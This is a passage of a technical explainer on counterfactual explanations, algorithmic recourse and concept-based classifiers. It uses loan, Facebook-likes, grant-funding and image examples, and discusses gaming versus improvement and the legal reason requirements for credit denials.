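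The numbers 6 and 15 depend heavily on how the data are divided into features. Lending Club reports a borrower's credit score as a narrow range, with each end as a separate feature. Twelve of Loan 4's explanations include at least one of these features, and one of the twelve consists of exactly the two. If the credit score were a single feature, it would be an explanation on its own, and the other eleven would no longer be irreducible. Loan 4 would then have four explanations and Loan 1 would have five.

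Another test on Loan 4 reproduced the two-threshold example with real data. Only the loan amount and the income could vary, and each received a SHAP value of 0.5. At the original threshold, changing either one was enough to change the decision. When the lender made the threshold 2.5 percentage points stricter, both had to change, but their SHAP values stayed at 0.5.

This is good evidence against dividing up a decision, but weaker evidence against contributions to a linear score. The stricter rule moves the threshold by about 0.15 log odds. A borrower who knew how much her loan amount and income had each lowered her log odds, and how far she was from the threshold, could have worked out that changing either one alone would no longer be enough.

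### Too many explanations

The second study used data on which of 10,822 Facebook pages 587,745 American users had liked. A logistic regression predicted which users were over 50, and a fictitious advertiser targeted the top 1 per cent, those with a predicted probability above 41.1 per cent.

One of the targets was a 34-year-old who had liked 64 pages. The advertiser would have left this user alone if any one of five pages had been missing, including those of Paul McCartney, Elvis Presley and Leonard Cohen. The search took a tenth of a second and gives the same result every time. SHAP, which relies on random sampling when there are many features, produced four different sets of top three pages in five runs, and only Paul McCartney appeared in all of them. (The sampling is necessary because SHAP was explaining the decision. For the log odds of a logistic regression, the exact contributions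 take one multiplication each.)

The user's predicted probability was 42 per cent, barely above the cut-off. The margin was about 0.04 in log odds, so removing any one liked page with a weight above that would have changed the decision, which makes each such page a complete explanation. The five pages were only a selection of these. In close cases, a counterfactual explanation can make a minor detail look like the reason for the decision, although removing it would have made no difference to someone slightly further from the cut-off.

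A single prediction can have a very large number of explanations. Marques-Silva and colleagues counted an average of 29,207.5 minimal sets per input across 37 datasets, even though they stopped counting at a million for any one input. These sets guarantee a prediction rather than change it, but they are computed from the same kind of sum.

In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) looked for minimal sets of concepts whose removal changes an image network's prediction. They removed a concept by altering the network's internal vector so that it had no similarity to the concept's direction. For photographs of cars that one network had classified correctly, the average number of sets per photograph ranged from 3 to about 1,600, depending on how they removed the concepts and how they searched. Some counts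 were low only because the search stopped early.

Someone therefore has to choose which explanations to show. Fernández-Loría and colleagues give each feature a penalty and search first for the sets with the largest effect relative to their penalty. In the Facebook study, they gave little-known pages a high penalty. One user's first explanation then changed from two obscure pages to four popular ones, including Pink Floyd and "American Idol". The new explanation is longer, but a reader is more likely to recognise the pages.

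With costs, sorting is also no longer guaranteed to find the best set. Finding the set with the lowest total cost is a version of the knapsack problem, which is hard when there are many concepts. If the costs were 3 for vague aims, 2 for the budget and 0.5 for the award, the procedure would report Applicant 1's vague aims first, although the budget and the award have a total cost of only 2.5.

Canizales and colleagues instead keep the sets that recur across many images, such as all the images of trucks that a network misclassifies. This helps a developer looking for a common fault, but it is of little use to a rejected applicant, because the most common explanation among other applicants may not apply to her.

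### Which values should replace the real ones?

The choice of replacement values, like the choice of a reference point for contributions, can change the answer completely. The table lists every explanation of the two rejections under each of four choices of replacement values.

| Replacement values | Applicant 1 | Applicant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| zero | {vague aims} | {vague aims} |
| average of all proposals | {vague aims}, {budget, award} | {partner} |
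| average of funded proposals | {vague aims}, {budget} | {partner}, {award} |
| best possible value | {vague aims}, {budget}, {award} | {partner}, {award}, {vague aims} |

Setting a concept to zero amounts to removing it. Applicant 2's lack of a partner can't appear in that row because there is almost nothing to remove. Fernández-Loría and colleagues acknowledge that removing evidence suits decisions that require evidence, such as flagging a card payment as fraud. For the opposite decision, they say, the explanation is often that there wasn't enough evidence, which doesn't tell an applicant what evidence was missing.

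An image experiment in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) shows the same limit. A network recognised a driveway with 69 per cent confidence, and removing a concept did not change the predicted class. Adding another concept afterwards changed the prediction to an apartment building in one trial and a runway in another.

The last row of the table shows only whether some value of a concept would have changed the decision. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) calls a set of features that could change the decision in this way a contrastive explanation, and reserves "counterfactual" for an explanation that also specifies the new values. It shows that the minimal sets of features are the same for both. The new values matter for Applicant 2. Her aims are in the last row, but they would have had to be almost perfectly clear to change the decision,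 whereas a partner score of about 0.23 would have been enough.

Averages create a further problem for yes/no concepts, because no proposal has the average prior-award score of 0.2. This didn't matter for contributions, since the score is linear, but it can matter for the decision, which is not linear. With an average budget, Applicant 1 scores −0.1 without an award and 1.4 with one. Four fifths of proposals have no award, so using the award score from one of them would leave her rejected. The explanation {budget, award} works only because the funder's formula allows an award score of 0.2.

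Replacement values can also leave someone with no explanation. If the funder were strict enough to reject the average proposal, a rejected proposal would still be rejected after its concepts were set to their averages. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lists having at least one explanation for every decision as one of its requirements. It also proves that no method can meet all of its requirements, because several combinations of them are contradictory.

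In the Lending Club study, Fernández-Loría and colleagues also tried replacement values that depend on the borrower. They predicted each feature from the other eleven, using linear regressions fitted to applicants whom the lender would approve. Loan 1 went from six explanations to one, and Loan 4 from fifteen to one. In both cases, the remaining explanation was a low income, and the loan amount no longer appeared. Loan 1's amount was \$16,122 above the average but only \$123 above its predicted value, which they take to mean that similar applicants ask for similar amounts.

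That reading is doubtful because one of the eleven other features is the monthly instalment, which determines the amount almost exactly when the interest rate and term are fixed. The predicted amount would therefore be close to the real one for any applicant, however unusual her loan. The two ends of the credit score range also predict each other, and for all four loans they differed from their predicted values by 0. A feature with a near-duplicate can therefore be missing from these explanations. If the funder scored letters of support as well as partners and used this method, neither could appear in Applicant 2's explanation, although the missing partner is her main problem.

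### Combinations that could not occur

Replacing one input while keeping the rest fixed can produce an impossible case. Loan 1 was for \$28,000, and its first explanation replaces this amount with the average, about \$11,900, but keeps the monthly instalment the same. The borrower would then repay about \$940 a month, or \$34,000 over three years, on a loan of \$11,900 at 13 per cent. The logistic regression still scores this case like any other.

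The same happens with concepts that always occur together, such as partners and letters of support. Much recent work tries to generate only plausible changes. *FCx* (2026) trains a neural network to propose counterfactuals that change few features and resemble real data. *SCALE* (2026), which works on images of cancer tissue, represents each concept by the average internal code of the ten image tiles that show it most strongly. Moving an image towards this average changes related features together, whereas adjusting a single unit would separate them. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) lets users switch concepts on or off, then redraws the relevant parts of the image while preserving the correlations between features.

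*Counterfactual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Dominici, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) builds the generator into the concept model. The model turns an image into a vector and computes concept scores and a class from it. When someone asks for a different class, the model samples a second vector near the first and uses the same networks to compute a new set of concepts that should lead to that class. In the paper's example, an x-ray shows both a narrow joint space and bone spurs, and the model predicts grade 2 arthritis. Removing only the bone spurs leaves the grade at 2. The generated counterfactual keeps the bone spurs but removes the narrow joint space, which changes the grade to 1.

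Dominici and colleagues tested their counterfactual generator on bird photographs with 118 concepts. Of the counterfactuals it generated, 99.0 per cent produced the requested species, compared with 66.2 to 95.2 per cent for four existing methods applied to an ordinary concept bottleneck model. The generator needed a few seconds per counterfactual, while the slowest existing method needed up to a few hours. For a linear classifier with two classes, the reason to use a generator would be plausibility rather than speed or success, since sorting immediately finds a smallest set whenever one exists. However, as Dominici and colleagues acknowledge, their generator does not guarantee the smallest possible change.

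Plausibility also conflicts with other aims. Counterfactuals that change the fewest concepts may resemble nothing in the data, so making them realistic may require changing many more. A generator could also appear plausible by always returning the same realistic example, so Dominici and colleagues measure variety too. *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) removes named concepts to explain why a model labels photographs as private. It reports the same conflict between criteria and adds that few datasets have the concept labels needed to check such explanations.

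Training the generator together with the classifier also changes the classifier. In a test with artificial shapes whose colour was strongly correlated with their class, changing the colour had an effect of 0.17 on an ordinary concept model's predictions and 0.02 on the jointly trained model's. Relying less on colour is probably an improvement, but a funder that adopted this method would be explaining a new classifier's decisions. The two applicants would still need an explanation of why the original classifier rejected them.

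## Does a high weight give a person a reason to act on?

The largest weight on the funder's list is for a named partner. That weight is of almost no use to Applicant 1, who is 0.9 points short and already has a strong partner. Applicant 2 is only 0.4 points short and has almost no partner involvement, so increasing it is a promising change for her.

A weight gives someone a reason to act only if she can change the concept, its score is not already at its limit, the change is large enough to take her total over the threshold, and she can afford it. If her total is $g$ points below the threshold, the concept score has to move by $g/|w_i|$, so a larger weight means a smaller change is enough. The other conditions depend on her proposal and her circumstances. In the table, one concept changes at a time and the others stay fixed.

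| Concept | Weight | Most Applicant 1 can gain | Score she needs | Most Applicant 2 can gain | Score she needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| named partner | +3.0 | 0.3 | out of reach | 2.7 | 0.23 |
| detailed budget | +2.0 | 1.6 | 0.65 | 0.2 | out of reach |
| prior award | +1.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.27 |
| vague aims | −2.5 | 2.0 | 0.44 | 0.5 | 0.04 |

An award would be enough for either applicant, but neither can get one at will. Applicant 1 can therefore realistically either raise her budget score from 0.2 to 0.65 or lower her vagueness score from 0.8 to 0.44. Vagueness has the larger weight and requires the smaller change, but improving the budget may still be the better choice. If a full point of budget detail takes her 10 days and a full point of clarity takes 20, improving the budget would take 4.5 days and clarifying the aims 7.2.

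### The cheapest change

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering inputs she can act on. Their method finds the cheapest way to do so. Let $a_i$ be the change in concept $i$, $A$ the set of changes open to her and $T$ the threshold. The problem is then

$$\min_{a\in A}\ \text{cost}(a) \quad\text{such that}\quad b + \sum_i w_i(c_i+a_i) \;\ge\; T$$

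The set $A$ excludes changes that nobody can make, such as becoming younger, losing a doctorate or having half a credit card. Because many inputs take only discrete values, Ustun and colleagues list the allowed values of each input, compute the cost of each in advance and pass the problem to an integer programming solver. In their experiments this took less than a tenth of a second per person. If no allowed combination reaches the threshold, the solver proves it, which a failed search would not do.

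The method needs a common scale for the cost of very different changes, and Ustun and colleagues use percentiles. Let $Q_i$ be the percentile of a score in the population, as a number from 0 to 1. One of their cost functions is the largest shift in any input,

$$\max_i\,\big|Q_i(c_i+a_i)-Q_i(c_i)\big|$$

so a cost of 0.25 means that the person has to move at least one input by 25 percentiles. The other adds up

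$$\log\frac{1-Q_i(c_i)}{1-Q_i(c_i+a_i)}$$

over the inputs, which makes progress more expensive near the top. Moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile costs 0.69, and moving from the 50th to the 55th costs 0.11. (Their paper prints the fraction the other way up, which would give improvements a negative cost.)

Percentiles are a poor measure of effort, though. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that a year in a job might be equivalent to \$5,000 of extra income in one lender's data and \$10,000 in a competitor's. The effort a change takes also differs from person to person. An applicant who employs an accountant can improve her budget in an afternoon, and one who has just had a baby may not be able to take a better-paid job. A lender that knew such things could give better advice, but Barocas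 and colleagues warn that collecting this information would seriously invade people's privacy.

Offering people several options helps. Ustun and colleagues repeat their search, each time excluding the combination of inputs it has just found, and call the resulting list a flipset. A credit model that turned down one person would have approved her if her most recent payment had been \$790 instead of \$0, or if she had carried a zero balance in four of the last six months instead of one. She can choose between these options without telling the lender why.

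### When the weights are the advice

Under some conditions, the list of weights really is the best advice. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, study linear models in which people want as high a score as possible and the cost of a change rises with its square. If all inputs are equally hard to change and changing one has no effect on the others, their solution reduces to

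$$a_i = \frac{\kappa}{2}\,w_i$$

where a larger $\kappa$ means that change is cheaper. People should then divide their effort in proportion to the weights. Their own concept scores do not appear in the formula, so everyone receives the same advice.

This result depends on there being no limits on the inputs. For Applicant 1, the smallest change in this squared sense that reaches the threshold is also proportional to the weights:

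$$a_i = (T-s)\,\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

It would raise her partner score by 0.13, her budget by 0.08 and her prior award by 0.06, and lower her vagueness by 0.10. But her partner score would then be 1.03, which is above the maximum, and she can't win 6 per cent of an award. Once we rule out such changes, the best advice depends on her current values.

### People whom no change can help

Some people have no recourse at all. If each input can move within its own range, the highest score a person can reach is

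$$s_{\max} = s + \sum_{w_i>0} w_i\,a_i^{\max} + \sum_{w_i<0} w_i\,a_i^{\min}$$

where $a_i^{\max}$ and $a_i^{\min}$ are the largest increase and the largest decrease open to her. She has recourse exactly when $s_{\max}$ reaches the threshold.

Suppose the funder becomes stricter and lowers the constant from −2.0 to −6.0. An applicant with a perfect partner, a perfect budget and no vagueness, but no prior award, now scores 3.0 + 2.0 − 6.0 = −1.0. With an award, she would score 0.5. Nobody without an award can get funding any more, although "prior award" has the smallest weight on the list and none of the weights has changed.

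Ustun and colleagues show that everyone has recourse if people can change every input and the classifier doesn't give everyone the same answer. A single input that people cannot change may be enough to leave some of them without recourse, as it does here. Using data on 30,000 credit card holders, Ustun and colleagues varied the strength of a lasso penalty, which can set weights to zero. Test error barely changed, but the stronger penalties left some people without recourse. Among those who still had it, the median effort required, as the paper measures it, rose from 0.20 to 0.39. A lasso penalty makes a list of weights shorter and easier to read, but it may remove the inputs a person could have changed.

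Part of the problem was an input that recorded whether someone had ever defaulted on a loan. Ustun and colleagues suggest replacing it with an input that records only recent defaults, which a person can change by waiting. They claim only that developers can reduce recourse without noticing, not that lasso penalties generally reduce it.

The training data matter too. Ustun and colleagues trained one credit model on people of all ages and another without anyone under 35, using the same ten inputs and setting both to approve the same share of people. To be approved, the median young adult would have had to move some input by 14 percentiles under the first model and 66 under the second. The difference came from who was missing from the training data, which an applicant could hardly have guessed from a list of weights.

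### Side effects

The calculations so far assume that an applicant can change one concept while the others stay the same. Suppose Applicant 2 brings in a partner, which raises her partnership score from 0.1 to 0.25. This adds 0.45 points, bringing her total to 0.05, enough to pass. But combining two organisations' plans may make her aims less clear. If her vagueness score rises from 0.2 to 0.25 as a result, she loses 0.125 points and her total falls to −0.075.

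Side effects can also help. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of a bank that approves a loan if

$$\text{salary} + 5\times\text{balance} \;\ge\; \$225{,}000$$

A customer with a salary of \$75,000 and \$25,000 in her account is \$25,000 short. According to the weights, she needs either \$25,000 more salary or \$5,000 more in the account. But if people save 30 per cent of what they earn, a raise of \$10,000 is enough, because it also adds \$3,000 to her balance and 10,000 + 5 × 3,000 = 25,000. Each extra dollar of salary then adds \$2.50 to the weighted sum, although the weight on salary is 1.

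In general, if raising concept $i$ by one unit causes concept $j$ to change by $e_{ij}$, the total effect on the score is

$$w_i + \sum_{j\ne i} e_{ij}\,w_j$$

The weight is only the first term. Training on past proposals does not reveal the $e_{ij}$, because two concepts can occur together without either causing the other.

Karimi and colleagues also applied the idea to real credit data from Germany. For a 32-year-old man, the easiest change was to wait six years if side effects were ignored. When side effects were included, it was to wait one year and ask for \$800 less credit, which also shortened the repayment period. Across 50 people whom a logistic regression had turned down, advice that ignored side effects required 39 per cent more effort on average. The direction of this result was guaranteed if the causal model was correct, since Karimi and colleagues prove that their method then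 never recommends an action that requires more effort. They had to assume which inputs affect which, and estimated the size of the effects by linear regression.

They distinguish inputs that cannot change at all, such as race, from those that can change but that nobody can set directly, such as a credit score. A prior award is the second kind of input. An applicant can't give herself one, but she can enter competitions, and a better project may win her an award as a side effect.

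Barocas and colleagues describe a loan that depends on income and time in the current job. An applicant who is advised to earn more, and does so by changing jobs, resets her time in the job and may still not qualify. If she waits for a raise instead, both inputs improve, and she needs less extra income than the advice stated. If the explanation mentions only her income, she cannot know that changing jobs could hurt her. Ustun and colleagues recognise the same danger in their flipsets. They suggest naming the inputs that must stay the same or recommending a slightly larger change than necessary.

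### A better score without a better project

An applicant to the funder can change her concept scores only by changing her proposal and having the first model score it again. A revision can change those scores without making her project any better.

| What Applicant 1 does | Vagueness score | Decision | Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| gets the funder to correct a wrong score from 0.8 to 0.4 | falls | accepted | unchanged |
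| adds numbered goals that she has no intention of pursuing | falls | accepted | unchanged |
| works out what the project should achieve and writes it down | falls | accepted | better |
| does the same in words that the first model doesn't recognise | unchanged | rejected | better |

The weight is −2.5 in every row. The last row is a particular risk for classifiers over concepts, because a concept score may depend on something other than what its name describes, as in the bird models that predicted tail colour from the head. Improving the thing named may then leave the score unchanged.

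*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) defines gaming as changing the prediction without changing the outcome the model is meant to predict, and improvement as making that outcome better. By these definitions, adding the invented goals is gaming if the funder trained its classifier to predict which projects succeed. If the funder trained it to predict which proposals reviewers would like, and reviewers like numbered goals, then adding them is improvement.

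Advice based on weights can easily encourage people to game the classifier. In Ustun and colleagues' experiments with German credit data, some flipsets included getting a telephone, which is unlikely to help anyone repay a loan. For a 28-year-old, one of the suggested changes was to go from no payments 60 to 89 days overdue to one. Presumably this input's weight has the wrong sign for advice because the input is closely correlated with other records of late payment, much as a suppressor can have a weight despite being unrelated to the class.

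*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) describes a hypothetical hospital that admits untested visitors only if a model predicts that they don't have Covid. Symptoms are useful for that prediction, so the easiest way for a coughing visitor to get in may be to take cough drops. This changes the prediction, but she is as infectious as before. The hospital could make the model rely less on symptoms, but the model would then predict less accurately.

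König and colleagues change the advice instead. They recommend the cheapest action $a$ for which

$$P(Y=1\mid do(a),\,x)\;\ge\;\gamma$$

where $Y=1$ is the good outcome itself, $x$ describes the person now, $do(a)$ means that she actually carries out the action, and $\gamma$ is the confidence she wants. Only causes of the outcome can satisfy this, so a visitor might hear that she should get vaccinated but not that she should suppress her cough. The classifier's weights do not appear in the condition. To make sure that she is then admitted, König and colleagues also design predictors that remain accurate after people have acted.

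This requires knowing what causes the outcome, and a funder may have little idea what makes research projects succeed. König and colleagues add that gaming is not always wrong, since some models perform morally questionable tasks. If the funder's classifier penalised applicants for their accent in a recorded interview, few people would blame them for imitating a different accent.

### Advice that stops working

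Gaming can also stop working once the funder refits its classifier. Suppose a consultant teaches every applicant to lower her vagueness score by 0.2 through wording alone. Everyone gains 0.5 points, but no project improves. If the funder then refits the classifier by least squares to the new proposals and the projects' actual results, the weights stay the same but the constant falls from −2.0 to −2.5. Applicants who follow the advice return to their original scores, and an applicant who doesn't scores half a point lower than before. If only some applicants had used the consultant, the weight for vagueness would probably have shrunk as well, because the vagueness score would be less informative about quality.

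Avasarala and colleagues analyse this cycle of publishing a model, letting people respond and training it again. They prove that the weights converge if people respond weakly enough to them, which in their model means a small $\kappa$. They also report that, in experiments on real and partly simulated credit data, accounting for causes during training gave people less incentive to change inputs that don't affect repayment.

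Improvements take time, so an applicant needs to know whether the advice will still hold when she reapplies. Barocas and colleagues cite a proposal by Wachter and colleagues to treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise that the lender will approve anyone who makes the recommended change, even if it has since changed its model. König and colleagues object that when the advice doesn't improve the outcome, such a promise would be "a binding commitment to misclassification". The lender would have to approve people it knows are unlikely to repay. When the advice does improve the outcome, the promise places little burden on the lender, because any accurate model would approve applicants who follow it anyway.

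### Editing the weights

Unlike the applicant, developers can change the weights. In the score $\sum_i w_ic_i$, changing a concept score by one unit changes the total by $w_i$, so the applicant needs the weights to judge what a change to her proposal would do. Changing a weight by one unit changes the total by $c_i$, so a developer needs the concept scores to judge what that change would do to this prediction.

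Oikarinen and colleagues used this to correct errors in their label-free model. They first looked for a wrong prediction on an image whose label was clear and whose concept scores seemed right, so that the weights were the likely cause. They chose a concept with a high score in that image that was important for the correct class but not for the wrong one. As with the hamper and the shopping basket, they then moved its two weights in opposite directions, each by

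$$\Delta w = \frac{d + h}{2c}$$

where $d$ is the wrong class's lead, $h$ the lead they want the correct class to have, and $c$ the concept score. The 2 is there because both changes close the gap. If the wrong class leads by 0.6, the desired margin is 0.4 and the concept score is 2.5, each weight has to move by 0.2.

With five such edits, Oikarinen and colleagues changed 10 of the 4.5 million weights in the final layer. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 71.98 to 72.02 per cent. The edits corrected 38 predictions and made 17 correct ones wrong. They affected only ten classes, which have 500 of the 50,000 validation images, so the net gain of 21 correct predictions raised accuracy on these classes by 4.2 percentage points. This figure is probably somewhat too high, since the researchers seem to have used the same images to identify helpful edits and to measure their effect.

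For a developer, a large weight that contributes to a mistake is a reason to act. She still has to check other images, because the 17 new errors did not appear among the five images that prompted the edits. Many mistakes have other causes. Oikarinen and colleagues mention wrong labels, missing concepts and wrong concept scores, which they could not fix by changing a weight in the final layer.

Other people who use a model can also act on a high weight if the model's design allows it. *Selective Concept Models* (Barker, Collins and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that lets users remove concepts without retraining it, for example to exclude a person's sex or attractiveness. The training procedure hides random sets of concepts and tells the classifier which ones are missing, so that it doesn't confuse a hidden concept with an absent one. The classifier is a neural network, so it can rely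 more on "wing colour" when a user removes "belly colour". In a linear classifier, removing a concept leaves the other weights unchanged.

### What people learn from explanations

Experiments are needed to show whether a list of weights or contributions leads people to act sensibly. A direct test would be to give rejected applicants different explanations, let them revise their proposals, and compare their new scores. The user studies of concept models by Oikarinen and colleagues and by Barker and colleagues measured other things.

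In one study, Oikarinen and colleagues showed online workers the ten highest-scoring images for each of the model's 4,505 ImageNet concepts. Workers agreed that the concept's name fitted the images in 76.4 per cent of ratings, compared with 65.2 per cent for names given to the neurons of an ordinary network. The study covered only images with very high scores, so a name that fits those may still be misleading for an image with a middling score.

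In the comparison of explanations for single predictions, workers surprisingly liked the sparse model's explanations no better than those of a version without a limit on the number of concepts. They saw only the names of the top five concepts, so they couldn't tell that these often account for 60 to 70 per cent of a decision in the sparse model but only a few per cent in the other. When asked why they preferred an explanation, they chose its relevance to the image about 80 per cent of the time and its relevance to the prediction about 60 per cent, but said it was more informative only about 30 per cent of the time. An applicant who judged explanations in this way might well be satisfied with a list of sensible concepts that had little to do with her rejection.

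Barker and colleagues asked people which concepts they would like to use to identify birds in photographs, and collected 900 selections. People differed in how many concepts they wanted, and they tended to choose ones that contained less information about the species. The model needed only 6 of the 28 concepts to reach its best accuracy. If people's intuitions about importance are this unreliable for birds, an applicant may also misjudge which part of her proposal matters most, and an explanation could help her if it identified the right part. The study doesn't show whether weights would identify that part, because it measured people's own preferences.

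### The reasons the law requires

Lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusing credit for decades. Barocas and colleagues describe the rules as they stood in 2019. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender has to state its specific reasons, in practice no more than four. It may not omit a principal reason, and it "must disclose the actual reasons for denial". Typical reasons are "length of employment" and "income insufficient for amount of credit requested".

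The official interpretation of Regulation B, first published in 1985, suggests two ways to find these reasons in a scoring system. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those who only just passed. With a linear classifier, both methods use centred contributions, but with different reference points. If grants fell under the same rules, comparing the applicant with all applicants would give the following reasons, with the number of points below average in brackets.

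- Applicant 1: vague aims (1.25), budget (0.8), no prior award (0.3)
- Applicant 2: no partner (1.2), no prior award (0.3)

If the main reason were chosen by the funder's largest weight, Applicant 1's would be "named partner", although her partner score was well above average. Barocas and colleagues add that the two methods are suggestions and that it is unclear whether lenders use them.

A reason that satisfies the rules may not help a person decide what to do. According to the official interpretation, a lender's notice can list "length of residence" without explaining that it was too short or how much longer it would have to be. The lender can also name something the applicant can't change. Barocas and colleagues defend giving such reasons because a rejected applicant deserves to know what counted against her, even if she can do nothing about it. A list of the easiest changes could hide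 that the decision depended mostly on something like race, and leave her believing that the outcome had been under her control. When the stricter funder rejects an otherwise perfect proposal, the applicant needs to know that the reason was "no prior award". Rewriting the proposal won't help, but she can object to the rule or apply elsewhere.

Lenders also gain some power by choosing which reasons to give. A borrower may qualify for an expensive loan after one change and for a cheap one after another, and a lender that tells her only about the first can profit if she follows its advice. Showing her every option would prevent this, but Barocas and colleagues note that enough such explanations would reveal the whole model, which most lenders want to keep secret.

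In 2019, legal scholars were still debating whether the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to an explanation. The official working party on data protection had concluded that the regulation requires at least explanations of specific decisions. A list of weights identical for every applicant would hardly meet that standard on its own.
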